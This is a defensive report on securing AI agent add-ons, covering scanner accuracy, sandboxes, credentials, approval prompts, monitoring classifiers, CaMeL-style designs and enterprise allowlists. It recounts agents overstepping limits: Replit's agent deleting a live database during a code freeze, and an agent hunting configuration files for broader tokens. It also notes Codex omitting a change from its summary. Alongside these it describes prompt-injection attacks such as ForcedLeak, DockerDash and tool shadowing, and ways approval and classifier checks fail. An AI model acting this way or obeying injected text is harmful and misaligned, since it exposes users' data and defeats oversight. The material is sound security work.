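Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, about the rate in the follow-up study with 157 confirmed cases. A scanner that catches 87% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate) would flag about 139 malicious skills and about 2,000 harmless ones.

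1. Of the 160 malicious skills, it flags 160 × 0.87 = about 139 and misses 21.

2. Of the 99,840 harmless skills, it flags 99,840 × 0.02 = about 1,997.

3. It raises 139 + 1,997 = 2,136 alarms in total, and 139 of them are right. That is about 6.5%.

The same scanner does much better where malicious skills are more common. The table applies it to 100,000 skills at three of the rates reported above.

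| Malicious skills per 100,000 | Source of the rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Follow-up study of 98,380 skills | 139 | 1,997 | 6.5% |
| 950 | Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub | 827 | 1,981 | 29% |
| 7,700 | Koi, ClawHub on 16 February | 6,699 | 1,846 | 78% |

This is why precision, the share of alarms that are right, does not carry over from a benchmark to a marketplace. The scanner built by Zhao and colleagues caught 95.2% of malicious skills with a precision of 80.2%, but half of the 234 skills in that test were malicious. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, only about 4% of its alarms would be right on a marketplace where 0.95% of skills are malicious. The real figure could be higher, because the harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge.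 The researchers also checked the skills it flagged before calling any of them malicious.

SpiderRating's numbers are close to those in the worked example. Its scan of ClawHub initially flagged 552 skills, of which 42 (7.6%) turned out to be malicious. No one outside the site has reviewed its work, but the result is about what one would expect from a reasonable scanner when few skills are malicious.

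Counting only skills that two scanners flag can still leave many false alarms, because scanners often make the same mistakes. Holzbauer and colleagues drew their 2,887 cases from skills that two quite different scanners both rated as serious, and nearly all of these cases looked harmless in context. Legitimate security tools and administration scripts contain the features that both kinds of scanner look for.

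In the worked example, an alarm still raises the chance that a skill is malicious about 40-fold, from 0.16% to 6.5%, while a skill without an alarm has a chance of about one in 4,700. Someone who can choose among several similar skills loses little by avoiding the flagged one. A marketplace that automatically deleted every flagged skill, however, would remove 1,997 legitimate skills along with 139 malicious ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend that marketplaces hold back skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 2,136 flagged skills would take one person about nine working weeks, compared with more than eight years for all 100,000.

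## Limiting what an add-on can do while it runs

Even a scanner that catches 87% of malicious skills lets some through, and no model resists every hostile instruction. Companies that deploy agents therefore need limits that keep the damage small even when an agent does what an attacker wants. These limits have to be enforced outside the model, for example by a firewall, so that text that manipulates the model can't change them.

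### Files, commands and the network

A sandbox limits which files a process can read or change and which programs it can start. If the client confines an agent's commands to one project folder, and a skill tells the agent to copy the user's saved keys from outside that folder, the command fails with an error. But the agent has to be able to edit the source code in the project folder, so it can still damage that code or leave an instruction file there for the next session.

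File limits work best together with network limits. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) wrote an MCP server that steals the user's SSH key and ran it in three setups. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not read the key.

Network limits are usually allowlists of the addresses a program may contact. An allowlist stops a script from sending files to an unknown server or fetching malware from one, as the altered GIF skill did. It does not stop theft through an address on the list. Help Net Security describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant in which hostile instructions arrived through a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the assistant to process the enquiry, it looked up sensitive records and sent them out in the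 address of an image, on a domain that Salesforce still allowed. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send data out in a plausible message.

The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Many skills would run into these limits. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, leaving out the most and least popular. Half showed signs of running shell commands, 31% of using the network and 13% of accessing credentials. Not every task needs all of a skill's abilities, so a strict sandbox might break fewer skills than these figures suggest. Blocking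 access to stored credentials looks like the least disruptive place to start.

### Credentials

A credential determines what an outside service lets the agent do. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, even if the agent had followed the attacker's instructions.

According to Help Net Security, Noma proposes asking whether an agent runs under a shared identity or one user's, whether its credentials cover only the task or a wider role, and whether they expire. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but a token that is valid for an hour still gives the thief enough time to copy a database. Narrow permissions also limit damage when there is no attacker. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, which it could not have done with read-only access.

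A narrow credential does little to limit an agent that can find a broader one. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. Credential limits therefore depend on the file sandbox. Somebody also has to decide what access each task needs, and a long task may stop halfway when its token expires.

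### Permissions for each tool and server

Beretta, Carlock and Pease note in *MCP Tools* that some clients, including VS Code and Claude Desktop, let users switch off individual tools on a server. A company that needs an agent only to search email can disable sending with little downside. But if the agent also needs to send email, an on-off switch can't allow messages to colleagues while blocking messages to a thief. A rule could allow sending only to the company's own addresses, though it would also block legitimate messages to customers.

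Companies can't rely on an add-on's publisher to supply these rules. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 skills. Only 770 of these skills used the allowed-tools field, and 59% of those listed fewer capabilities than the files in their folder had. The field also can't be used to declare access to credentials.

Bühler and colleagues designed AgentBound to enforce permissions separately for each MCP server, without changes to the server's code.

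1. Each server comes with a manifest, which lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network.

2. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions, such as read-only access to one folder and a connection to one web address.

3. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that has only the approved folders, environment variables and addresses.

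4. If a request goes beyond the manifest, AgentBound stops the run.

The container added up to about 400 milliseconds to a server's start and less than a millisecond to each later operation. Writing the manifests takes more effort, so the researchers had a language model draft them from the source code. They sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, most of whom did not reply, and report an accuracy of 80.9%. This is encouraging, but the figure appears to be based on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable.

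The researchers also tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. Based on their descriptions, it blocked eight of the attacks and part of a ninth. It stopped a maps server that secretly switched to another address and a rug pull that targeted configuration files. It missed a clock server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. Neither server exceeded its permissions, so limits on individual servers could not have caught this kind of tool shadowing.

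AgentBound runs the server in a container, but not the agent. In Invariant's test with the addition tool, Cursor itself read the SSH key and passed it to the server. A local server in a container without network access would have received the key but could not have sent it on. The container does not help with a remote server, which already runs on the attacker's machine, or with a skill's scripts, which run wherever the agent runs commands. AgentBound also installs a server's package before it closes the network, so malicious installation code would have a brief chance to connect.

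### Asking the user

Human approval can catch an action that breaks no technical rule, such as an email to an unfamiliar but permitted address, but people approve almost everything. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence from an experiment in which paid testers became less careful over time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

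Users' decisions also seem to depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for a single permission. A plan is easier to judge than a command, although users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Smaller studies show why users stop reading approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was unclear about what the command would do.

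*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. A client that learns from past approvals could therefore learn from its users' fatigue. Attackers can also exploit fatigue by triggering one prompt after another. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this tactic always worked against a simulated approver when the client set no limit on prompts, and worked 45–60% of the time with a limit. The study assumed how the approver would behave, so the result shows that rate limits may not be enough but doesn't predict how real people would respond.

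Narrower permissions may help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specified boundary, such as one folder, rather than to every use of a tool. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. That ratio is imprecise because the study had only 16 participants, but a lasting permission for one folder is safer than one for the whole disk.

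### What clients do instead

One alternative is to let commands run without an approval prompt as long as they stay inside a sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, and Codex and GitHub Copilot take the same approach. Its safety depends on how the sandbox is configured.

A second model can also check the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the client allows file reads and edits inside the project without a check, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so instructions in a hostile web page cannot reach it directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty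 in a session, the client goes back to asking the user for approval. A separate program scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds any.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers stopped 143, only six of which the classifier had allowed. This result, like most of the evidence for auto mode, comes from the company that sells it. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they may have cared less about the consequences.

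The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

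Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's automatic review mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it. Codex's review seems to have made a bigger difference, since attacks on the same model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. The README attack published in July worked on Claude Code with auto mode on, so auto mode does not stop every attack.

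On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, the default in Claude Code, would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises using the mode in isolated environments.

### Harmless tools in harmful combinations

An attacker can still steal data through an agent even if every tool passes all these checks. The attacker needs a way to get instructions in, access to private data, and a way to get the data out, and each of these can come from a different add-on.

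Suppose a company's support agent has only three tools: an MCP server that reads support tickets, another that searches customer records, and a skill for posting updates to a public status page. Anyone can submit a ticket.

| Add-ons in use | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Tickets and customer records | A hostile ticket makes the agent look up records, but the agent cannot send them anywhere |
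| Tickets and status page | A hostile ticket makes the agent post a false update, but without private data |
| Customer records and status page | The agent might publish a record by mistake, but no outsider can tell it to |
| All three | A hostile ticket makes the agent publish customer records |

A reviewer who checked each pair would find no way for an outsider to steal data. Checking pairs is also a lot of work. Twenty add-ons make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a twenty-first adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three.

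Asking the same three questions about each add-on is quicker: does it bring in untrusted text, can it reach private data, and can it send anything out? Twenty add-ons require 60 answers. The company can then prevent any one session from combining all three abilities, counting those of the client's own tools. A coding agent that can already read files and use the internet needs only one add-on that brings in untrusted text to have all three, which is how a server with two read-only tools could do so much harm in ContextCrush.

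Noma, a vendor, says that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted text and have access to sensitive data, so a single server can have all three capabilities. It also says that a typical company's agents have well over a hundred high-risk tools, by its own definition of high risk. Help Net Security describes Noma's sample only as "hundreds" of popular servers and skills.

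Some attacks require only that an assistant can read untrusted text and run code. In the DockerDash attack, instructions hidden in the metadata of a Docker image (a packaged program) got Docker's Gordon assistant to run commands on the developer's machine.

Separating the abilities makes agents less useful. A support agent that answers customers by email needs to read tickets, consult records and send messages. The company can instead restrict how the agent uses these abilities, for example by letting it look up only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket and reply only to that customer's registered address.

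### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a research design published in 2025, tracks data as it moves between tools. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two models, one that can call tools but never reads untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no tools.

1. A planning model sees the request and the available tools, but not the bill. It writes a short program to read the file, find the amount and account number, and make the payment.

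2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the file.

3. A second model without tools reads the bill and returns the amount and account number.

4. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with who may see them.

5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might refuse an account number that came from an untrusted file, or require the user to confirm it.

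If the bill contains an instruction to email the user's passwords, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends email. A false account number could still reach the payment step, so the last check is essential.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) summarise the published results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile text in tool results, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

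The small loss in completed tasks partly reflects the choice of tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, and built 60 tasks that all do. A checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, a step that a plan written in advance may not include. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks.

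Later work on CaMeL has improved parts of the design but not removed this limit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen and has the planner write branches and loops in advance, which helps only with situations the planner can foresee. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks 22 of CaMeL's 28 benchmark policies before the program runs. But 22 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks failed under both CaMeLoT and CaMeL because the plan did not do what the user wanted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together. The planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so the researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool description. A company would have to do the same for any MCP server that lacked this documentation.

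Two related designs reduce or rearrange this work. FIDES also labels data by source and checks the labels before an action, but its deployed version treats data with no label as trusted. Progent keeps the existing agent and checks each tool call against rules about the call's inputs. Progent reports cutting attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In AgentDyn's tests, however, its usefulness fell sharply because accurate rules are hard to write for a large set of tools.

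Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of these security results come from fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the defence. Researchers had earlier tested twelve defences that train the model or filter its text. Most had seemed nearly perfect, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Progent did better in a small test by Narisetty and colleagues. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one weak model and one attack template, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

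CaMeL's planner has to read tool descriptions to know which tools it can use, and a skill can shape the plan only if the planner reads it too. A poisoned description or malicious skill would therefore reach the trusted planner before it writes the program. The policy checks might still block a harmful step, but AgentDojo does not test whether they do. CaMeL therefore looks more useful against a hostile bug report from a legitimate server than against a skill written by an attacker.

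### What logs can establish

When these limits fail, investigators need to find out which add-on was responsible. Noma distinguishes MCP calls, which defenders can log, from the influence of a skill, which they cannot. This distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified, because a log can show exactly what an MCP server received and returned, but not whether the returned text led the model to take another action later.

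| What an investigator wants to know | MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could read | Tool descriptions, if the client saved them, and every result | The skill's files, if the client recorded which version and parts it loaded |
| What the add-on received | The inputs to each call | Nothing directly; only the agent's later commands and calls are visible |
| Whether it caused a later action | Uncertain | Uncertain |

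Suppose an agent with three skills loaded deletes a folder. Finding the same deletion command in one of the skills would be strong evidence that the skill caused it, while finding only advice to free up disk space would be much weaker evidence. An investigator could rerun the task in a sandbox with and without each skill, repeating each test because the model's output varies. The tests would show what each skill tends to cause, but could not prove what caused the original deletion. They would also require the original files, memory and model version, which the company may no longer have.

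Companies can make such investigations easier by saving the text the model read at each step, the tool descriptions in use and a hash of each skill. These records will contain customer data and perhaps passwords, so they need protection and a deletion date. Companies should also keep records that don't depend on the agent, such as file comparisons. In NVIDIA's test, a file comparison would have exposed the change that Codex omitted from its summary.

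## How an organisation approves, tracks and removes add-ons

A sandbox or a narrow credential limits what an add-on can do, even if the IT department has never heard of it. But a company cannot review, update or remove add-ons it doesn't know about, and the usual ways of tracking software tend to miss add-ons.

### Why ordinary software controls miss add-ons

Companies mostly control software when somebody installs it. A work laptop may ask for an administrator's password before it runs an installer, and device-management software reports which programs are on each machine. Neither control is likely to catch a skill, because an employee can add one by copying a folder of text files. An employee connects to a remote MCP server by adding a web address to the client's settings and perhaps signing in to an account. This installs no program on the laptop, and the connection looks like other encrypted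 web traffic.

Office staff can add skills as easily as developers can. Borah (2026) points out in *5 Claude Agent Skills Risks Every CISO Should Know*, a post for the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, that people with no technical background can add a skill on Claude's website with one click. When a developer downloads a SKILL.md file from GitHub, nothing appears in the company's security logs.

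Some products let users install add-ons unless an administrator restricts them. According to Anthropic, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any MCP server by default. Anthropic checks the connectors in its own directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a more cautious default for Enterprise customers. Their staff can use plugins, but cannot upload them or build ones with MCP servers until an administrator allows it.

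The figures on unapproved use are weak. Borah cites more than 53,000 exposed agents that security teams could not see, but names no source and doesn't say how many belonged to companies. Forever Security's finding that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder is better evidence, because it comes from company machines. It shows that staff use agents in ways a security team would be unlikely to approve, but not how many have installed an unapproved add-on. A company would probably learn more by searching its own laptops for skill folders and MCP settings, and by checking which outside services staff have connected to their accounts.

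### The life of an add-on in a company

A company that wants to control add-ons must decide for itself which ones to allow, because clients can only enforce that decision.

| Stage | What the company does | What current clients can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists each add-on with its version, users, server address and credentials | Very little |
| Named owner | Makes one person responsible for it | Nothing |
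| Review | Checks the files, the publisher and the access requested | Nothing; a client cannot tell whether a review took place |
| Allowlist or private marketplace | Decides what staff may install or connect | Copilot and Claude Code restrict marketplaces and MCP servers, ChatGPT restricts plugins, and Codex restricts MCP servers |
| Pinned version | Records the exact version it reviewed | Claude Code can pin a plugin to a commit or to a ZIP file's hash |
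| Monitoring | Watches what the add-on does | Copilot and Codex can send usage records to the company's own system |
| Renewed review | Repeats the review after a change | Copilot can switch off automatic updates, but this does not freeze a remote server |
| Removal | Withdraws access and cleans up | Copilot can block a plugin or server, but this does not undo its effects |

The owner of an add-on should be someone who uses it, because security staff can judge its files but seldom know whether a team still needs it. Without an owner, an add-on can stay installed for years after the project that required it ends.

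An organisation's inventory has to cover what staff have installed, including skills they copied by hand, so a vendor's catalogue of available add-ons cannot replace it. ChatGPT administrators, for example, can export a list of public plugins with their developers, versions and verification status, but the list can be up to 48 hours old and leaves out plugins built inside the company.

### GitHub's managed settings

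In GitHub Copilot, for example, a single file, managed-settings.json, covers both plugins and MCP servers. Its values override a user's own settings files, and Copilot fetches it at sign-in and refreshes it every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). Each company keeps the file in a GitHub repository. This lets administrators track every change and review it before it takes effect, according to GitHub's *About enterprise-managed plugin standards*. A company that adds a reason to each change also gets a record of its approvals.

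| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| enabledPlugins | Installs a named plugin for everyone, or blocks it | Any plugin the company has not named |
| extraKnownMarketplaces | Adds marketplaces and controls automatic updates for each | Plugins from other marketplaces |
| strictKnownMarketplaces | Limits plugin installation to the listed marketplaces | Whatever those marketplaces publish later |
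| allowedMcpServers | Blocks every MCP server that is not on the list, apart from built-in ones | Changes that the operator of an approved server makes |
| deniedMcpServers | Blocks the listed servers, even if they are also on the allowlist | GitHub's own servers, which are exempt |

The marketplace restriction, which GitHub (2026) released as a preview on 25 June, also turns off Copilot's built-in marketplaces. An empty list blocks every marketplace. Because a plugin can include its own MCP server settings, GitHub advises companies to use the server allowlist as well.

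An allowlist with imprecise entries can let in servers or versions that the organisation never reviewed. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, an entry can identify a server by its name, its web address or the exact command that starts it. Users choose the names, so someone could give an unapproved server the name of an approved one. An exact command is safer, but GitHub's sample configuration includes one that fetches the "latest" version of a browser-control server. A company that copied this entry would approve every future release of that server without seeing it. It should put a version number in the command instead.

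Some add-ons fall outside the policy. The server lists don't apply to MCP servers that a repository defines in its custom agent profiles, so a company has to block those with the cloud agent's firewall. None of the settings approves or blocks an individual skill or instruction file. If a developer copies a skill from a website into a project, the marketplace restriction doesn't apply, though the sandbox and permission rules still limit what the agent can do with it.

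Coverage also varies between machines and clients. A company can send the policy from GitHub's servers, through device-management software or as a file. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that if a company uses a file, machines that never receive it have no restrictions. GitHub extended the policy to the Copilot app and its cloud agent in July, and GitHub (2026) describes any client outside the policy as a gap. A company whose developers also use Claude Code or Codex must write a separate policy for each.

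Large companies can let individual teams depart from the central list of approved marketplaces. In August, GitHub described team settings as adding to the central ones, but according to its current documentation, a team's list replaces the central list. A team that wants one extra marketplace must therefore repeat all the approved ones in its own list, and an administrator must check that the team hasn't added any others.

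VS Code adds two layers of control through device policies and GitHub's organisation settings. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* recommends setting any overlapping control in only one of them where possible. That makes it easier to find out why a server did or didn't start.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's controls

Several Claude Code settings have the same names as GitHub's but don't always work the same way. When Copilot receives MCP allowlists from several sources, a server has to be on every list. Claude Code combines the lists, so a user can add servers to the company's list unless the administrator turns on allowManagedMcpServersOnly. A company that wants no exceptions can deploy a fixed set of servers in managed-mcp.json, which also stops plugins from adding their own servers.

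Claude Code's marketplace restriction applies only at the marketplace level. Anthropic warns that an approved marketplace can still list a plugin that a local command rebuilds in every session. Blocking such plugins requires a separate setting. Loose skills are easier to control in Claude Code than in Copilot, because PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a security vendor's guide, lists an option that blocks skills users add themselves. Recent versions of Claude Code can also load skills from MCP servers, so an administrator who approves a server for its tools may also be admitting its instructions. Anthropic provides a setting that turns off skills from MCP servers, except those from claude.ai connectors.

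OpenAI has separate controls for ChatGPT and Codex. In ChatGPT, administrators can decide whether staff may install a plugin, or install it for them. Enterprise customers can make these choices separately for each role. Some plugins have an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI reviews these for quality, reliability and usefulness, but tells companies to do their own privacy and security reviews. For Codex, the controls are in a file called requirements.toml. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex starts an MCP server only if both its name and its command or web address match an approved entry. OpenAI's examples give the command without its arguments. If Codex ignores the arguments, approving a general-purpose launcher such as npx could allow any package it can start.

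| | GitHub Copilot | Claude Code | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | Only from listed marketplaces | Only from listed marketplaces | Administrators allow, install or disable each plugin |
| MCP servers | Company lists can only narrow each other | Users can extend the list unless a second setting locks it | Codex checks both name and identity |
| If the client cannot fetch the policy | Uses a saved copy, or restricts work if the company requires a fresh one | Can start from a saved copy | Codex uses a valid saved copy, or else runs without the cloud rules |
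| A notable gap | Servers in custom agent profiles | Remote Cowork sessions, which read no policy from the user's device | Skills can keep working after an administrator disables the app they came with |

The third row describes Codex as of June 2026, and OpenAI may have changed it since. Running without the rules lets developers keep working when the service is down, but an employee could also avoid the rules by blocking the connection. A company can prevent this by putting the same rules in a protected file on each machine. GitHub made the opposite choice, so a developer who is offline, such as on a plane, may not be able to use Copilot at all.

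Administrators can't easily be sure that a policy reaches everyone. For example, Cowork, Anthropic's desktop tool for office work, runs on Claude Code, but its sessions never fetch the settings entered in the claude.ai console. The marketplace lists are an exception because the website enforces them itself. On a user's own machine, Cowork normally reads the policy stored there, but a session on Anthropic's machines has no stored policy to read. Administrators should therefore test the policy in every product their staff use. In Claude Code, they can try to add an unapproved server and check that it is blocked.

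### Approving one plugin

Suppose a developer asks to use the release-notes plugin from the earlier example. It contains one skill and connects to a remote MCP server that looks up bug reports. The head of the release team agrees to be its owner, and a security engineer reviews it.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX Security recommends asking who controls the tool, whether the company can verify its code, and whether the company will know when the code changes. OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, though it is unclear whether the MCP figure includes servers that its scanner had not flagged. The three questions are a good start, but they don't cover what the tool can access, so the engineer adds two more.

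| Question | Evidence | Finding in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The publisher's website names the same repository and server address | The same small company runs both |
| Can we verify what it runs? | Every file in the skill, and a test run with decoy credentials | The script is harmless, but the skill links to setup instructions on an outside page; nobody can inspect the server's code |
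| Will we know when it changes? | A commit hash for the files, and a saved copy of the tool descriptions | Yes for the files, only partly for the server |
| What access does it need? | The permissions on the sign-in screen, compared with the task | It requests write access to the bug tracker but only needs to read |
| What else can the agent reach in the same session? | A list of its other tools, files and network access | Private source code, together with bug reports that strangers can write |

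The last finding is the most serious, because a hostile bug report could get the agent to send private code to the server.

The engineer approves the plugin with these conditions:

1. The company copies the plugin into its own marketplace and replaces the link with fixed instructions. Changes to the author's repository, including a Plugin4Shell attack, can then no longer reach the installed files.

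2. The administrator adds that marketplace and the server's exact web address to the allowlists, and turns off automatic updates.

3. The bug tracker's administrator issues a token that can only read one project and expires after 90 days.

4. The agent runs in a sandbox with the commit messages and earlier release notes, but without the source code. Most of what it could leak is then text that the company plans to publish anyway.

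5. Copilot asks a person before it uploads any changes. GitHub's "ask" rule requires a new approval each time, even if the user has turned on automatic approval for everything else.

The approval also requires the owner to stop using the plugin if the tool descriptions change without notice, if the server receives anything other than bug numbers and search words, or if another company buys the publisher. The approval expires after six months unless the owner renews it.

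The company could detect changed descriptions by downloading the list of tools every day and comparing it with the saved copy. A hostile server could return a harmless list to this check, so the descriptions that users' own clients receive are better evidence. Copilot can record those descriptions, along with commands and tool inputs.

A publisher's own instructions can help a reviewer decide whether to approve an add-on. Atlan, a data catalogue company that sells to businesses, publishes a guide for rolling out its Claude Code plugin. In the guide, Atlan says that the Mac and Windows versions are not yet natively signed and that the preview channel is not approved for production use. The plugin also records prompts and tool data by default. A reviewer could reasonably approve it for a small trial but refuse a wider rollout. Atlan also advises administrators to pin the version they reviewed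 and to try the settings on one machine first.

### When an installed add-on turns out to be hostile

Removing a malicious plugin from a marketplace leaves installed copies in place, so the company has to find them. It should also assume that the agent has already followed some of the plugin's instructions. A sensible order is as follows.

1. Revoke the tokens that the add-on or its server could use, and block the server's address on the company network. This should come first, because a new policy can take about an hour to reach Copilot clients that are already running.

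2. Block the plugin and its server in the managed settings. It is best to block the server by address, since users can rename it. In Claude Code, an address without a port number blocks only the standard port, so an entry should cover all ports.

3. Save the plugin's files, the agent's logs, its memory and its settings from each affected machine before changing anything. Investigators need them to find out what happened.

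4. Search for every copy. Claude Code, for example, keeps installed plugins in a folder in the user's home directory, and staff may have copied a skill into other clients or shared projects. Besides the file's hash, the company should search for the server's address and distinctive sentences, which also turn up altered copies.

5. Replace every credential that the agent could read while the add-on was installed, including those that don't appear in the logs. This has to happen on a clean machine, or the add-on may steal the new ones too.

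6. Clean up hooks, settings, instruction files and memory, in the same order as on a single user's machine. If the add-on ran unknown code outside a sandbox, it is safer to reinstall the whole machine.

7. Review what the agent produced during that time, such as code, published packages and emails. A hidden change to a product can harm customers long after the plugin has gone.

When removing a plugin, an organisation can easily overlook the accounts connected to it. According to OpenAI, uninstalling a plugin from Codex leaves its bundled apps installed until the user or an administrator removes them in ChatGPT. Disabling an app can also leave the plugin's skills working. The organisation should therefore remove both the plugin and its apps, then revoke their access at the outside service.

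In the release-notes example, most of these steps would be short because the agent had one token with read access to one project and could not read the source code. If the developer had installed the same plugin privately and run it from an ordinary account, the company would have to replace every password and key on the developer's laptop. It might also have a legal duty to notify customers.

Investigators may have few records to examine. PromptArmor's guide to Codex says that OpenAI's Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of ChatGPT activity, does not cover Codex on a user's own computer. A company can have Codex send its own usage records, but PromptArmor warns that users can change this setting during a session and suggests using a hook that the administrator controls. The company has to set this up before an incident, since it can't recover records that Codex never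 made.

### Recommendations and the cost of strict control

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Agentic Skills Top 10 in March 2026. According to Borah, the list includes malicious skills, compromised suppliers, excessive permissions, weak isolation, untracked skills, and skills that behave differently in different clients. OWASP's separate top-ten lists for agents and for MCP cover related risks, including supply-chain weaknesses and "shadow" MCP servers that staff run without approval. A company can use these lists to check that it hasn't forgotten a type of risk, but a team with few reviewers still has to set its own priorities because the lists don't show which risk is most likely to affect that company.

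The security consultancy Trail of Bits (2026) gives more practical advice in a post about systems that approve cryptocurrency transfers. It wrote the post after the October theft from the exchange Binance, in which the attackers also misused an internal AI tool. Trail of Bits recommends listing every service that can request an approval, who can use it and what it can authorise. It says companies should require a new approval when those details change, and try a forbidden action to prove that the controls block it. It also recommends that they rehearse an incident and record how long they take to contain it. All of these steps would work for add-ons too.

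Practitioners disagree about what a company should do first. A company with neither an inventory of skills nor limits on credentials and network access should probably set the limits first, because they protect it while it is still searching for add-ons. Borah's claim that every other security control is "blind" without an inventory goes too far, because a sandbox can stop an unknown skill from reading a password just as well as a known one. An inventory becomes essential when the company has to find and remove a hostile add-on.

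Vendors also disagree about how much to record. By default, the records that Copilot exports leave out prompts, answers and tool data, because these may contain source code or secrets, while Atlan's plugin records them. Fuller records help investigators but expose more information if someone breaks into them. Vendors also differ on updates. OpenAI lets administrators import a marketplace from GitHub and update its plugins every day, which delivers security fixes quickly but can also install a malicious change to a plugin that was already approved, known as a rug pull.

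Strict allowlists take a lot of staff time to run. If staff request 100 add-ons a month and each review takes three hours, the company needs about two full-time reviewers. Pinning versions adds to this work because each update, including security fixes, needs another review. Staff also have to wait for tools that might save them time.

A long wait for approval can also make the company less safe. A skill is only text, so an employee who cannot install one can paste its instructions into a conversation, and no marketplace restriction will detect this. They can also use a personal account on a private computer, where the company has no logs and no sandbox. None of the vendors publishes figures on how often strict rules lead employees to do this, but the risk is a good reason not to give every add-on the same review.

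A company could approve a skill within a day if it contains only text, comes from a known publisher and runs in a sandbox without credentials. It could reserve the full review for scripts, hooks, remote servers and anything that handles customer data. Some clients can enforce part of this distinction. The coding tool Cline, according to its documentation, lets a company provide its own remote servers and block those that users add. Staff also need a simple way to report an add-on they have already installed, and they will probably keep quiet if the first person to report one is reprimanded.

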